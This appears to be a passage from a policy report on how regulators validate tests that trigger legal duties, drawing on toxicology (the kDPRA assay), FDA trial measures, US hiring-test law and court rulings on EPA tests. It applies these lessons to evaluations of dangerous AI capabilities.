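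In the United States, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) brings together federal agencies (16 in 2018) to assess new tests, especially those that could replace animal testing. The main international guidance is the OECD's 2005 *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* of new test methods, usually called Guidance Document 34. It was written for biological tests, but the OECD notes that its principles may apply to other kinds of tests.

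Validation establishes a test's reliability and relevance, according to the definitions reproduced in *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies* (van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues, 2022). Relevance means how well the test measures or predicts the effect of interest and whether it is useful for a particular purpose. A test is "never valid in an absolute sense", only for a defined purpose. Messick and Kane held much the same view of educational tests. But validation in toxicology mostly covers scoring, generalisation and extrapolation, while separate laws determine which duties follow from a label.

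### One test from protocol to adoption

The kinetic direct peptide reactivity assay (kDPRA) is a test for strong skin sensitisers. Many skin allergies begin when a chemical bonds to proteins in the skin, so the test measures how fast the chemical reacts with a peptide, which is a short chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It uses no animals or living cells. The companies BASF and Givaudan led the study described in OECD's *Validation Study Report of the Kinetic Direct Peptide Reactivity Assay (kDPRA)* (2021).

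They began with the narrow purpose of separating Category 1A chemicals from all others. A negative result doesn't show that a chemical is harmless, since it may still belong in Category 1B.

They then wrote a protocol that people outside the project could follow. A technician mixes the chemical with the peptide at five concentrations and measures how much peptide is left at six time points. If d is the percentage of peptide used up, ln(100 − d) should fall in a straight line as the concentration rises. The steepness of that line, divided by the time, gives the reaction rate. For DNCB, a strong sensitiser, the steepness after 10 minutes is 0.134 per millimole per litre, giving a rate of 0.22 litres per mole per second. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the highest rate at any of the six time points, here −0.65. A spreadsheet does the calculation so that nobody can pick convenient data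 points. The protocol went through four versions in six months.

The two companies repeated the test on 12 chemicals to see whether they could reproduce their own results and each other's. Next they transferred the protocol to five laboratories that were new to the test. Most needed only two or three practice runs, and none needed hands-on training.

The assay then went through a *ring trial*, in which several laboratories run the same method on coded samples. A separate company coded 24 chemicals, and all seven laboratories tested them without knowing which was which. The OECD's *Peer Review Report of the Validation of the Kinetic Direct Peptide Reactivity Assay* (2021) reports that classifications were 96% reproducible within laboratories and 88% between them. If the second figure means that the laboratories agreed on 21 of the 24 chemicals, its 95% interval runs from about 69% to 96%.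 Most disagreements involved chemicals near the cut-off.

BASF and Givaudan changed the cut-off during the project. They started with a published value of −1.1, but cinnamic aldehyde, the chemical they used to check each run, scored close to it. Cinnamic aldehyde belongs in category 1A, but it fell there in only four of BASF's seven runs and none of Givaudan's eight. The companies then built a larger dataset and chose a new cut-off of −2.0, which classified the chemical correctly in all 15 runs.

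The next question was *predictive capacity*, or how well the test's results match reference data. For skin allergies, the reference data usually come from a mouse test, in which researchers apply the chemical to the ears and measure cell growth in nearby lymph nodes. For some chemicals there are also results from human volunteers.

| Comparison | Strong sensitisers correctly identified (sensitivity) | Other chemicals correctly cleared (specificity) |
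|---|---|---|
| Peptide test against mouse data | 38 of 45 (84%) | 116 of 135 (86%) |
| Peptide test against human data | 21 of 33 (64%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| Mouse test against human data | 18 of 33 (55%) | 82 of 90 (91%) |

The first row may slightly overstate the test's performance, because the developers chose the cut-off using the same 180 chemicals. The effect is probably small, since they had only one number to adjust. How likely a positive result is to be correct also depends on how common strong sensitisers are. They made up a quarter of these chemicals. If they made up only a tenth of the chemicals a regulator saw, 60% of positive results would be false alarms, while only about 2% of chemicals that tested negative would be strong sensitisers.

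The developers also had to define the *applicability domain*, the range of chemicals for which the test works. Six of the 186 chemicals they tried gave no usable result. Vanillin, for example, interferes with the fluorescent dye that shows how much peptide is left. Other chemicals react with a part of skin proteins that this peptide lacks. One is glutaraldehyde, a strong sensitiser that the test misses.

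Five outside experts then reviewed the study against 12 criteria. Validation bodies in Europe, Japan and the United States nominated three of them. The review's organisers, who came from the two countries that had proposed the test (Germany and Switzerland), chose the other two. The panel met twice with the developers and twice without them, and had full access to the analyses. It found the test valid for its stated purpose but warned that its accuracy would need to be reassessed if anyone combined it with other tests.

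National coordinators at the OECD endorsed the reports in April 2021, about three years after the study began, which was quick for the field.

### When the reference data are wrong

In the table, the peptide test looks worse against human data than against mouse data, but the mouse test was no better at identifying strong human sensitisers. A new test's results can therefore differ from the reference test's and still be correct.

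Van der Zalm and colleagues argue that regulators shouldn't expect a new test to match an animal test more closely than the animal test matches itself when repeated. Suppose the animal test gives the right answer for 90% of chemicals and its errors are random. Two runs of it would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A new test that was also 90% accurate, with independent errors, would agree with the animal test equally often. A perfect new test would agree with it 90% of the time and would seem to be wrong about one chemical in ten. The standard is therefore fair for a new test about as good as the animal test, although a much better test could exceed it.

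Researchers disagree about how reproducible the mouse test is. Van der Zalm and colleagues cite research that found low reproducibility. OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) acknowledges such findings, but reports that an expert group found the test's labels highly reproducible after excluding poor-quality studies. The group calls this conclusion preliminary because few chemicals had several results to compare.

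Even a reproducible label can be wrong for people. On 56 chemicals with both mouse and human data, the mouse test identified 94% of the human sensitisers but cleared only 22% of the chemicals that don't sensitise people. The 22% seems to be based on just nine chemicals. Hoffmann (2018) reports corresponding figures of 85% and 50% on another set of 128 chemicals. Anyone who quotes a test's accuracy therefore needs to say which reference data it came from.

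Human data are better in principle, but they are scarce and hard to use. The OECD group collected 2,277 results from tests on volunteers, but most of the tests had used a single dose, which was often too high or too low to determine the chemical's category. The group could decide whether a chemical was a sensitiser for only 66 of its 196 reference chemicals, and only 11 of those 66 were non-sensitisers.

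None of the older non-animal tests was good enough alone to show whether a chemical is a sensitiser, so OECD's *Guideline on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2023) combines them under fixed rules. One rule uses three tests and classifies the chemical by any two results that agree. A result too close to a test's cut-off doesn't count towards the two, so the rule gave no answer for 34 of 168 chemicals, for which regulators would need other evidence. For the rest, its sensitivity against mouse data was 82%, compared with 74% when every chemical was given an answer. Its specificity was 85% either way.

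### What validation costs, and whether ring trials are worth it

A validation study costs $300,000 to $500,000 on average, according to *International harmonization of test method validation* (Harrill, 2025). Laboratories struggle to find the money, and projects stall when key staff leave or samples are hard to ship across borders.

Failed validations can cost far more. In 2004, ICCVAM received a proposal to validate a test that used the growth of human breast cancer cells to detect chemicals that act like the hormone oestrogen. Researchers spent several years on the protocol and testing. ICCVAM stopped the study in 2011, after it had cost more than $4 million, because a fairly minor difference in procedure had kept different laboratories from reproducing the results.

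Van der Zalm and colleagues, a group that includes regulators and an animal-welfare organisation, think full ring trials are often too slow and expensive. They also point out that a ring trial may reveal more about the laboratories' skill than about the test. If only one laboratory will ever run a test, they would accept evidence that the laboratory can reproduce its own results. For other tests, they would have a second laboratory with no experience of the method try it on a few coded chemicals. Older animal tests were adopted without formal validation. The rabbit test for eye irritation, for example, dates from 1944 and became an OECD guideline in 1981.

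Other toxicologists consider ring trials indispensable, because they expose problems that the inventors of a test can't see. In past trials, laboratories read the same instructions differently, and one manufacturer's plastic dishes varied between regions. Defenders also deny that the trials cause most of the delay. The ring trial for one skin allergy test, KeratinoSens, took less than a year, but the OECD adopted the test only about five years later.

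The oestrogen study kept an unreliable method out of the guidelines, but a small transfer study might have found the problem for much less money. It seems sensible to require the small study first and save the full trial for tests that pass it and that many laboratories will use.

Van der Zalm and colleagues would judge a new test on five elements, in whatever order suits it:

- **Fitness for purpose:** the test provides the information a particular regulatory decision needs, with an acceptable level of uncertainty.
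- **Human biological relevance:** the test reflects how the effect occurs in people.
- **Technical characterisation:** its developers have measured its reproducibility and accuracy, and defined its applicability domain.
- **Data integrity and transparency:** others can check the data and see the limitations.
- **Independent review:** outsiders examine the evidence, more closely for novel uses.

The second element is the biggest change from past practice. It lets developers argue from biology when the animal data are poor or missing, so a test no longer has to reproduce an animal result to be credible.

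The OECD is revising Guidance Document 34. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026), from the programme of a European toxicology congress, gives an expected completion date of 2027. Kovatch lists the questions the revision has to settle, including whether a ring trial with three or more laboratories and many chemicals is always necessary, and whether results that depend on machine learning need their own transfer study.

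The main addition will be *readiness criteria*, which help validation bodies decide whether a test is mature enough to justify an expensive study. Harrill describes draft templates that cover a test's regulatory use, main sources of variation and reproducibility in the developer's laboratory. For computational models, the draft criteria include a documented software version, quality-controlled training data, access for independent reviewers and a check for wrong predictions.

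### What would carry over to AI tests

AI developers could adopt the early steps almost unchanged. They could state which decision a test is for, fix the protocol and check whether another team gets the same score. This should often be cheaper than in toxicology because there are no samples to ship or cells to keep alive, though outside teams would need access to unreleased models.

AI tests would also benefit from applicability domains, which specify where a test's results are valid. A hacking test might be suitable for models that run commands themselves but not for those that only give advice. The domain can also differ for high and low results. The OECD guideline for one cell-based allergy test accepts positive results but disregards negative ones for chemicals that dissolve much better in oil than in water, because the test misses sensitisers of this kind more often. A rule for AI could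 similarly accept a high score from any run but disregard a low score if the model ran out of tokens.

AI regulators could also borrow toxicology's "inconclusive" result for scores that fall too close to the cut score. The duty would then stay in place until the developer had better evidence.

Ring trials would need a different design for AI tests. Toxicologists want every laboratory to get the same answer, and so do AI testers when they all use identical prompts, tools and budgets. But when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, the best evidence against the claim is the highest score any team can get. A coordinator could therefore run the trial twice, first with a fixed method and then with each team's own method. Suppose four teams score 30%, 31%, 32% and 33% with the fixed method, and 35%, 38%, 40% and 61% with their own. In that case, the fixed method is highly reproducible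 but badly underestimates what the model can do.

Predictive capacity is much harder to show for AI tests. The peptide test's developers could check it against dozens of known strong sensitisers, but there is no comparable list of known dangerous AI models. Trials with people and records of real misuse could gradually supply some reference cases. Until then, AI developers are like toxicologists without good animal data, and have to argue that a test requires the same skills as the real task.

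The time validation takes is the other obstacle. Human skin reacts to chemicals in much the same way from decade to decade, so a test that takes three years to validate can stay useful for a long time. At the pace METR found, AI time horizons would double ten times in three years, becoming about a thousand times as long. A fixed set of tasks would probably be far too easy by the time anyone had validated it. Unlike chemicals, AI models might also have been trained on the test tasks by then.

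Regulators could instead validate the procedure for writing and grading tasks, and let testers replace the tasks often. Toxicology has a similar shortcut: after validating a test, the OECD can set performance standards that include a list of reference chemicals, and developers of a closely related test then have to show that it performs well enough on that list. AI testers could run each new batch of tasks on a fixed group of older models whose results on earlier tasks they already know. This would show whether the new tasks work like the old ones for models at those levels of ability, but not for a model stronger than any in the group.

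## Written rationales in medical trials and hiring tests

Toxicologists validate a test once, and companies in many countries can then rely on it. Drug makers and employers more often choose or write a test for their own purpose, so US regulators have asked them to justify that use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a written rationale before a company relies on a measure in a major trial. Federal hiring guidelines call for a validity study when an employer's test rejects one group much more often than another. The government now plans to repeal those guidelines.

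### What FDA asks of a trial measure

A company that claims its drug helps patients feel or function better has to measure whether it does. The FDA calls such a measure a *clinical outcome assessment*. The score may come from the patient, a clinician, an observer such as a parent, or a standard task such as a timed walk.

In its final guidance *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (October 2025), FDA asks companies for a rationale with evidence for each part, and cites Kane's 2013 paper as a source for this approach. FDA also no longer divides validity into types. It now treats what it used to call content validity as one kind of evidence among several.

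The company first describes the *concept of interest*, FDA's term for the construct. It then describes the *context of use*: which patients take the test, where and how they take it, how the trial works, and how the scores will become a trial result. A change in context can change the concept. Adolescents can rate their own pain, but two-year-olds can't, so a trial in small children might have to measure pain behaviour that a parent can see. Finally, the company explains how the concept relates to something patients care about in daily life, which FDA calls a "meaningful aspect of health".

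### Eight components for one walking test

In one of the FDA's invented examples, a company tests a treatment for "Disease Z", which affects how well people can use their legs. Because patients' surroundings and activities differ so much, the company gives everyone the same three tasks rather than relying mainly on a questionnaire about daily life. One task is the 6 Minute Walk Test, which records how many metres a patient covers in six minutes. The company will compare distances six months after randomly assigning patients to treatments.

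FDA doesn't write out the rationale for this example. The entries below are one way to complete it for the walking test, mostly using kinds of evidence FDA suggests.

| Component | What the company would claim | Evidence it could offer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Type of assessment | A standard task suits walking capacity better than a questionnaire | Patients' homes and routines differ widely |
| B. Coverage | The walk captures the important parts of walking capacity | Judgements by patients and clinical experts |
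| C. Administration | Staff at every site run the test in the same way | A manual, training records and spot checks |
| D. Understanding | Patients understand what the instructions ask them to do | Interviews with patients and a pilot test |
| E. Scoring | Distance is a suitable score, even when a patient stops early | A rule for incomplete walks, with reasons |
| F. Other influences | Practice, tiredness and expectations don't dominate the score | Practice walks beforehand, and staff who don't know who received the treatment |
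| G. Measurement error | A patient whose health is stable covers about the same distance each time | Repeat tests a week or two apart |
| H. Link to daily life | Patients who walk further in the test also manage better outside it | Correlation with patients' own reports |

FDA wants more evidence for the more doubtful parts of a rationale. A patient's rating of nausea needs little support for component H, because nausea is itself what the patient cares about, but a walking test in a clinic corridor needs more. FDA suggests comparing performance tests with patients' reports in an earlier trial, and expects the company to state in advance how strong a correlation it predicts.

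Errors in both measures will weaken that correlation. Suppose the true correlation between walking capacity and daily functioning is 0.6, and the reliabilities of the walking test and the questionnaire are 0.9 and 0.8. The company should then expect to observe a correlation of about 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.8), or 0.51. Squaring this gives 0.26, so walking distance would account for only about a quarter of the variation in patients' reports. That might be enough to support a claim about walking, but a claim about leg function in general would need the other two tasks as well.

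FDA's own example also shows how easily a concept can shift. The text names leg muscle strength as one of the three concepts, but the table replaces it with "mobility and balance", measured by the Timed Up and Go test. In this test, a patient stands up from a chair, walks a short distance and sits down again. A company would have to show that poor balance wasn't slowing patients down if it claimed to measure leg strength this way, but not if it claimed to measure mobility and balance.

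The eight components establish what a score means but do not cover Kane's decision step. FDA published separate draft guidance in 2023 on how to construct trial results and how large an improvement must be to matter to patients. Whether to approve the drug is a further legal question.

The guidance is not binding, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. FDA expects some rationales to need fewer than eight components and others more. For medical devices, it applies the guidance under its "least burdensome" principle, asking for the minimum information that will adequately settle the regulatory question. It may also consider how collecting more evidence would affect patients and the development of treatments. But it generally advises companies against first using a new measure in the trial meant to support approval, because by then it may be too late to learn that the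 measure doesn't work.

### When a hiring test needs a validity study

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court applied this ban to requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

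Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to explain how an employer could defend a test. The duty to validate a test begins when it has an *adverse impact*, a marked difference in selection rates between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 men and 35 women pass. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact.

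This ratio also has a cut score, and chance alone can push a result below it. If men and women both have a true pass rate of 50%, two groups of 100 will still produce a ratio below four-fifths about one time in ten. The Guidelines therefore let agencies consider statistical significance as well.

An employer whose test has an adverse impact can defend it with any of three kinds of study:

- **Criterion-related:** scores predict or correlate with important parts of how people do the job. A sales firm might compare applicants' scores with their later sales.
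- **Content:** the test is a representative sample of important parts of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
- **Construct:** the test measures a characteristic, such as spatial reasoning, that other evidence has shown to matter for the job.

The Guidelines still divide validity studies into criterion-related, content and construct types because nobody has updated them since measurement specialists abandoned that division. They also require a lot of documentation. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), Justice Department lawyers who consider the Guidelines unlawful count 34 "essential" items for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. A study that lacks one is incomplete unless the employer can justify the omission.

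In court, the person suing must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. In 1989 the Supreme Court shifted the burden of persuasion on business necessity to the person suing, but Congress returned it to the employer in 1991.

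### What was wrong with Albemarle's study

The Supreme Court examined a validity study closely in Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975), using an earlier set of EEOC guidelines. A paper mill in North Carolina required applicants for skilled jobs to pass two tests of general ability, one verbal and one non-verbal. Years after adopting the tests, and about four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to validate them. The psychologist spent half a day at the mill and designed a study that plant officials then ran without supervision. The study compared the test scores of 105 employees, in ten groups of jobs, with supervisors' rankings of their work.

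The Court found four faults. First, the two tests together correlated significantly with the rankings in only two of the ten groups, and the company had not analysed the jobs to find out which ones needed similar skills. Second, supervisors had ranked employees by who did "a better job", so nobody could tell what they had been judging. Third, most of the jobs studied were near the top of their lines of work, but the company used the tests to select people for jobs at the bottom. Fourth, the employees studied were experienced and almost all white, while many applicants were young, inexperienced and not white.

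The patchy results are weaker evidence against the tests than they look. With about ten people in a group, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a moderately useful test would often fall short. But the company had to prove that the tests were job-related, and its study was too small to do that.

AI developers could easily repeat the last two faults, which are both failures of extrapolation. For example, security professionals who do well on practice networks may also succeed against real companies, but an AI model that memorized published solutions may not.

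### The Guidelines in 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised EEOC that the Guidelines violate both Title VII and the Constitution. It argued mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid those results. It also concluded that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, which is far less than the Guidelines demand. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that EEOC had already decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, but stresses that the opinion does not end employers' liability.

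National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing the Guidelines, effective January 2027. On that timetable, the Guidelines would still be in force in December. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines' record-keeping rules separately, but DirectEmployers (2026) reports that in June the government renewed its approval for them, without change, until June 2029.

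Withdrawing the Guidelines would leave the law in place. People could still sue, and states could still enforce their own rules. An employer whose test has a disparate impact would still have to show that the test is job-related, but would no longer have an agreed method for doing so. National Law Review therefore recommends that employers keep their validation records, and notes that courts may continue to use the Guidelines' principles. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires selection methods to be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job.

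The constitutional argument is about treating people differently by race, so it has little bearing on a rule about AI models. The complaint about burden is more relevant, because a regulator could easily produce a list of 34 items for AI tests, and a small developer might find it as hard to follow as small employers find the Guidelines.

### What companies did in response

Employers have relied on the Guidelines for decades to validate hiring and promotion practices, according to SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. But an employer can avoid the duty to validate by dropping the test or changing the results, and the Guidelines allow employers to switch to a procedure with less adverse impact.

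New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a lawsuit. The company that wrote the exam was ready to supply evidence of its validity, but the city didn't take up the offer. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The case shows that a duty to justify a test can lead people to abandon it before anyone has examined whether it is valid, though one case can't show how common this response was. An AI developer could likewise avoid running a test that might trigger a duty, unless the rule also requires the test.

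Costs are harder to establish. Lawyers writing in National Law Review say validation has made testing programmes costly and difficult to defend, which is plausible but not specific enough for a regulator to budget from. The cost depends heavily on the type of study. A content study of a typing test could be fairly cheap. A criterion-related study, which checks whether scores correlate with job performance, needs many people. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study needs about 194 employees to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A firm that hires 20 people a year for the job would need almost ten years of recruits, or would have to test its current staff, as Albemarle did.

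It is also unclear whether validation improved hiring. Finding out would require comparing the people employers hired with and without a duty to validate their tests. A count of essential documents measures only how much employers had to write, and a court victory shows only that a study met a legal standard.

FDA's guidance is too recent for its effects to be visible, since FDA announced the final version in November 2025, after a draft in 2022, and drug trials often take years. FDA writes that its general process for choosing a measure has worked well for several assessments, but it gives no figures and doesn't compare submissions with and without the written rationale. It could make that comparison from its own files, for example by checking whether reviewers now find fewer serious faults in new measures once a trial is under way.

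### Burden, timing and failure

| | FDA's guidance | US hiring law |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the argument | The company that wants to use the measure | The employer that uses the test |
| What prompts it | A plan to base a trial result on the score | A marked difference in selection rates |
| When it is due | Preferably before the main trial | After the difference appears, and sometimes during a lawsuit |
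| How much evidence | More where the doubt is greater | Fixed lists of essential items, plus technical standards |
| If it fails | The score may not support the claimed benefit, and the company must find better evidence or another measure | The employer loses its main defence and may have to stop using the test and compensate people |

FDA's timing suits dangerous AI abilities much better than hiring law's does. Adverse impact is visible in an employer's own records, so hiring law can reasonably require a study only after a sign of trouble appears. When a hacking score understates a model's ability, there may be no sign of trouble until someone uses the model in an attack. A developer that began its validity argument then would, like Albemarle, be looking for evidence to defend a decision it had made long before.

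The FDA's approach also has a safer default. A company can't sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug works, so if it uses a poor measure, it doesn't get approval. An AI rule works the same way if it keeps a duty in place until the developer has ruled out a danger.

One advantage of the hiring Guidelines is that an employer can look up what a sufficient study contains. At FDA, reviewers decide how much evidence is enough for each component, and a company may not know until it asks. That works because FDA encourages companies to consult it early and has specialists to answer them. An AI regulator without such staff might have to start with a short, fixed list of required evidence, even though some items would be unnecessary for some tests.

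Both systems put the burden on whoever wants to rely on the score, which for AI could be either the developer or the regulator.

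## What courts ask of a test that triggers duties

When a regulator uses a score to impose a duty on a company, the company can usually challenge the decision in court. American and European judges have heard many such challenges to decisions based on laboratory tests. They mostly leave the science to the regulator and examine its reasons for relying on the test, so their rulings show how strong a regulator's written argument has to be.

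US courts must set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a 1983 case about airbags and automatic seat belts, the Supreme Court explained that an agency must examine the relevant evidence and rationally connect the facts to its choice. If the agency hasn't given a good reason, judges may not supply one for it.

### A test that missed a leak

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a leaching test to predict how much poison will seep out of buried waste. A technician grinds up a sample, mixes it with an acidic fluid and measures the contaminants in the liquid. The test simulates a town landfill full of rotting garbage. The EPA assumes that a contaminant will be diluted 100 times before it reaches the nearest drinking-water well, so waste counts as hazardous if the liquid contains at least 100 times the drinking-water limit. For arsenic, the cut score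 is 5 milligrams per litre.

In *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the use of the leaching test on spent potliner. Potliner is the carbon lining of aluminium smelting pots, and once spent it contains cyanide, arsenic and fluoride. In 1996, EPA banned companies from burying it untreated and used the test to decide whether they had treated it well enough. One Reynolds Metals plant in Arkansas did nearly all the treatment, heating crushed potliner in a kiln with limestone and sand.

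The treated waste passed the test, but the liquid draining from Reynolds's landfill contained 6.55 milligrams of arsenic per litre, above the limit of 5, and 2,228 milligrams of fluoride, 46 times the limit of 48. Reynolds had buried the potliner alone, so it stayed extremely alkaline, which makes arsenic and fluoride dissolve more easily. In a town landfill, other waste would have made it less alkaline. EPA admitted that the test was "not a good model" for this kind of disposal but kept treating any waste that passed as compliant.

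The judges held that this was arbitrary. They wrote that a model doesn't have to fit every case perfectly, but an agency must fully defend it once someone challenges it. They also found that EPA was relying on assumptions it knew to be wrong. EPA replied that treatment in the kiln destroyed most of the cyanide, but that gave no reason to trust the test. The judges left open whether the test might work for potliner treated in other ways.

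EPA also objected that the landfill measurements didn't exist when it made the rule. The judges considered them anyway, because EPA had since reopened the question of whether its standard worked. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it exempted models because of their low hacking scores, learned that those models were carrying out real attacks, and then reconsidered the test but kept it without explanation.

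The judges struck down the ban on burying untreated potliner along with the test, because Congress had meant the ban and the treatment standard to work together. With only the ban in force, companies could neither bury the waste nor store it, and might have had to stop making aluminium. The ruling left EPA without a rule for potliner, although the court offered to delay its order while EPA wrote a temporary one. A court could similarly strike down an AI rule that keeps a duty in place until there is a valid score. It might accept such a rule if the duty is extra security, which a developer can provide, but not if the duty is a ban on release and there is no valid test that could lift it.

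### How much evidence is enough

Mining and electricity companies had challenged the same leaching test five years earlier, in the D.C. Circuit's *Edison Electric Institute v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1993). They argued that waste from processing minerals doesn't go to town landfills. Two-thirds of those landfills took in less than 8,000 tons of waste a year, and for at least four kinds of mineral waste, a typical facility produced more than that. EPA itself had written that such waste was unlikely to come into contact with the acids that form in decaying garbage.

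The judges allowed EPA to use one worst-case scenario for all industrial waste, since it is hard to predict where a given load will end up. But they required "some rational relationship" between the test and mineral waste. EPA could meet that requirement by showing either that such waste might plausibly go to a town landfill or that it met similar conditions elsewhere. It had evidence for neither, so the judges sent the rule back.

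EPA returned with 14 cases in which mineral waste had, or might have, ended up in town landfills. It called only two "likely". In one of those two, an eyewitness had seen smelter waste being dumped. In *Association of Battery Recyclers v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit agreed that this evidence was inconclusive but found it sufficient for mineral waste in general.

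The court rejected the test for waste from plants that once made gas for towns. Those plants had stopped producing waste about 40 years earlier, so it would now reach a landfill only if someone cleaned up an old site. EPA cited an industry handbook that listed town landfills as an option for non-hazardous waste. The majority agreed that such disposal was possible but saw no evidence that it had happened or was likely to.

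Judge Randolph, who had written the *Columbia Falls* opinion, dissented. EPA had no specific evidence for most of the 358 kinds of mineral waste the rule covered, but it had listed 14 examples for gas-plant waste alone. The majority answered that nobody had challenged the test for any other particular kind. Judges may therefore never examine the weakest part of a regulator's argument if no company objects to it.

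An eyewitness and a few uncertain cases are very little evidence by the standards of toxicologists, who usually want to see a test work in several laboratories. McGarity and Wagner, in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, reviewed 30 years of challenges to EPA's models and found that courts are generally this lenient, rarely requiring an agency to check a model against real-world data before using it. A company that argues only that a model could be more accurate usually loses. But if the company shows that the model fails for its own location or type of activity, the agency must respond with evidence.

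Agencies have usually lost when they gave vague answers to specific, well-documented criticisms, but the results are not entirely predictable. One appeals court ordered EPA to validate a model of air pollution for two power plants on Lake Erie, even though EPA had already refined the model in four validation exercises. McGarity and Wagner consider that ruling exceptional.

Courts also defer less to agencies on what statutes mean than they once did. Congress had told EPA to make sure its leaching test "accurately predicts" leaching, and in 1993 the judges deferred to EPA's undemanding interpretation of that phrase. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in 2024, so if an AI law called for accurate tests, judges would decide for themselves what accuracy it required.

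### Error rates in tests of waste water

EPA won a similar dispute over tests that use living things in the D.C. Circuit's *Edison Electric Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). Laboratories put fish, water fleas or algae in wastewater at several dilutions and see whether it harms their growth or reproduction. Electricity companies and other dischargers argued that these tests were too erratic to use for enforcing permits.

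Toxicity in this sense has no true value apart from the tests, so nobody can check the results against a sample of known toxicity. The judges accepted that EPA could support the tests with other evidence. In a study across many laboratories, more than 90% completed the approved tests correctly, and other studies linked laboratory results to harm in real rivers. The judges thought it unrealistic to demand a study of that link for every river. An AI regulator has no independent measure of hacking ability either, but it could make a similar case from repeat runs by different teams and from studies linking scores to real attacks.

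EPA found false positives in 1.3% of cases, while the companies claimed rates between 12.5% and 56% from the same data. EPA counted a false positive when a test found toxicity in clean water. The companies counted any result above the sample's median toxicity, but even a very precise test will give many results above the median. They also converted the results to another scale before analysing them, which made the results look more variable by raising the standard deviation from 0.43 to 1.47 times the average. EPA's figure was within the range for chemical tests it had already approved.

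The judges saw a real problem behind the companies' complaint. If a permit allows a toxicity of 3 units, a discharger whose water usually scores 2 will violate it whenever chance produces a 4. But chance also lets some dischargers pass when they should fail. The judges asked whether the variation was excessive, and found that EPA had shown it wasn't.

EPA had designed the tests to favour dischargers, limiting false positives to 5% and false negatives to 20%. A test of dangerous AI abilities would probably need a different balance. If 100 out of 1,000 models were dangerous, a test with those error rates would miss 20 of them and needlessly flag 45 harmless ones. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless duty, the misses would do almost nine times as much harm as the false alarms. A law that clearly directs the regulator to err on the side of safety would help defend a more cautious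 test. McGarity and Wagner found that judges defer more to agencies' cautious models under such laws.

A valid method can still give a wrong result. EPA warned against seeking a civil penalty based on a single test, and the D.C. Circuit left dischargers free to argue later that a particular result was wrong. A developer should likewise be able to accept a hacking test as valid and still dispute its own score, for example because the grader made mistakes.

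### Where the Daubert factors apply

The dischargers also argued that the water tests had to meet the standard for expert evidence from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case, because EPA would use the results as evidence in court. The judges disagreed, because the rules of evidence govern what a trial court may admit, not how an agency sets up the tests that will produce evidence. They added that an agency can't ignore its own criteria without explanation when those criteria overlap with *Daubert*.

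*Daubert* would matter later, if a score became evidence at a federal trial. The government might sue a developer for breaking a rule, or an injured person might call an expert to testify that a model's score showed it was dangerous. The judge would then decide whether the jury could hear the expert, using factors such as these:

| *Daubert* factor | What a judge could ask about a hacking score |
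|---|---|
| Whether anyone can test the method, and has | Has anyone compared scores with success against real companies? |
| Peer review and publication | Have outside experts examined the test, including its secret items? |
| Known or potential error rate | How often does the test miss capable models or flag harmless ones? |
| Standards for carrying it out | Did the testers follow a fixed protocol for prompts, tools and budgets? |
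| General acceptance | Do specialists accept the test for this purpose? |

The factors are a guide, and expert testimony doesn't have to satisfy all of them. The error rate of an AI score would often be hard to establish, because so few models are known to be dangerous.

The testimony must also fit the question at issue. The Supreme Court's example was the phases of the moon, which can help show whether a night was dark but not whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night. By the same reasoning, an expert could use a model's score on practice networks to show that it can exploit certain flaws, but would need more evidence to show that it could shut down a power grid. Since 2023, the federal rule has said explicitly that whoever offers the testimony must show that it is more likely than not reliable.

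### Manifest error in the European Union

EU courts also defer to regulators on complex science, but they can annul a decision for a "manifest error of assessment". Regulators must be able to show that they considered all the relevant factors. The dispute over the hazard label for titanium dioxide tested how far judges can go in checking this.

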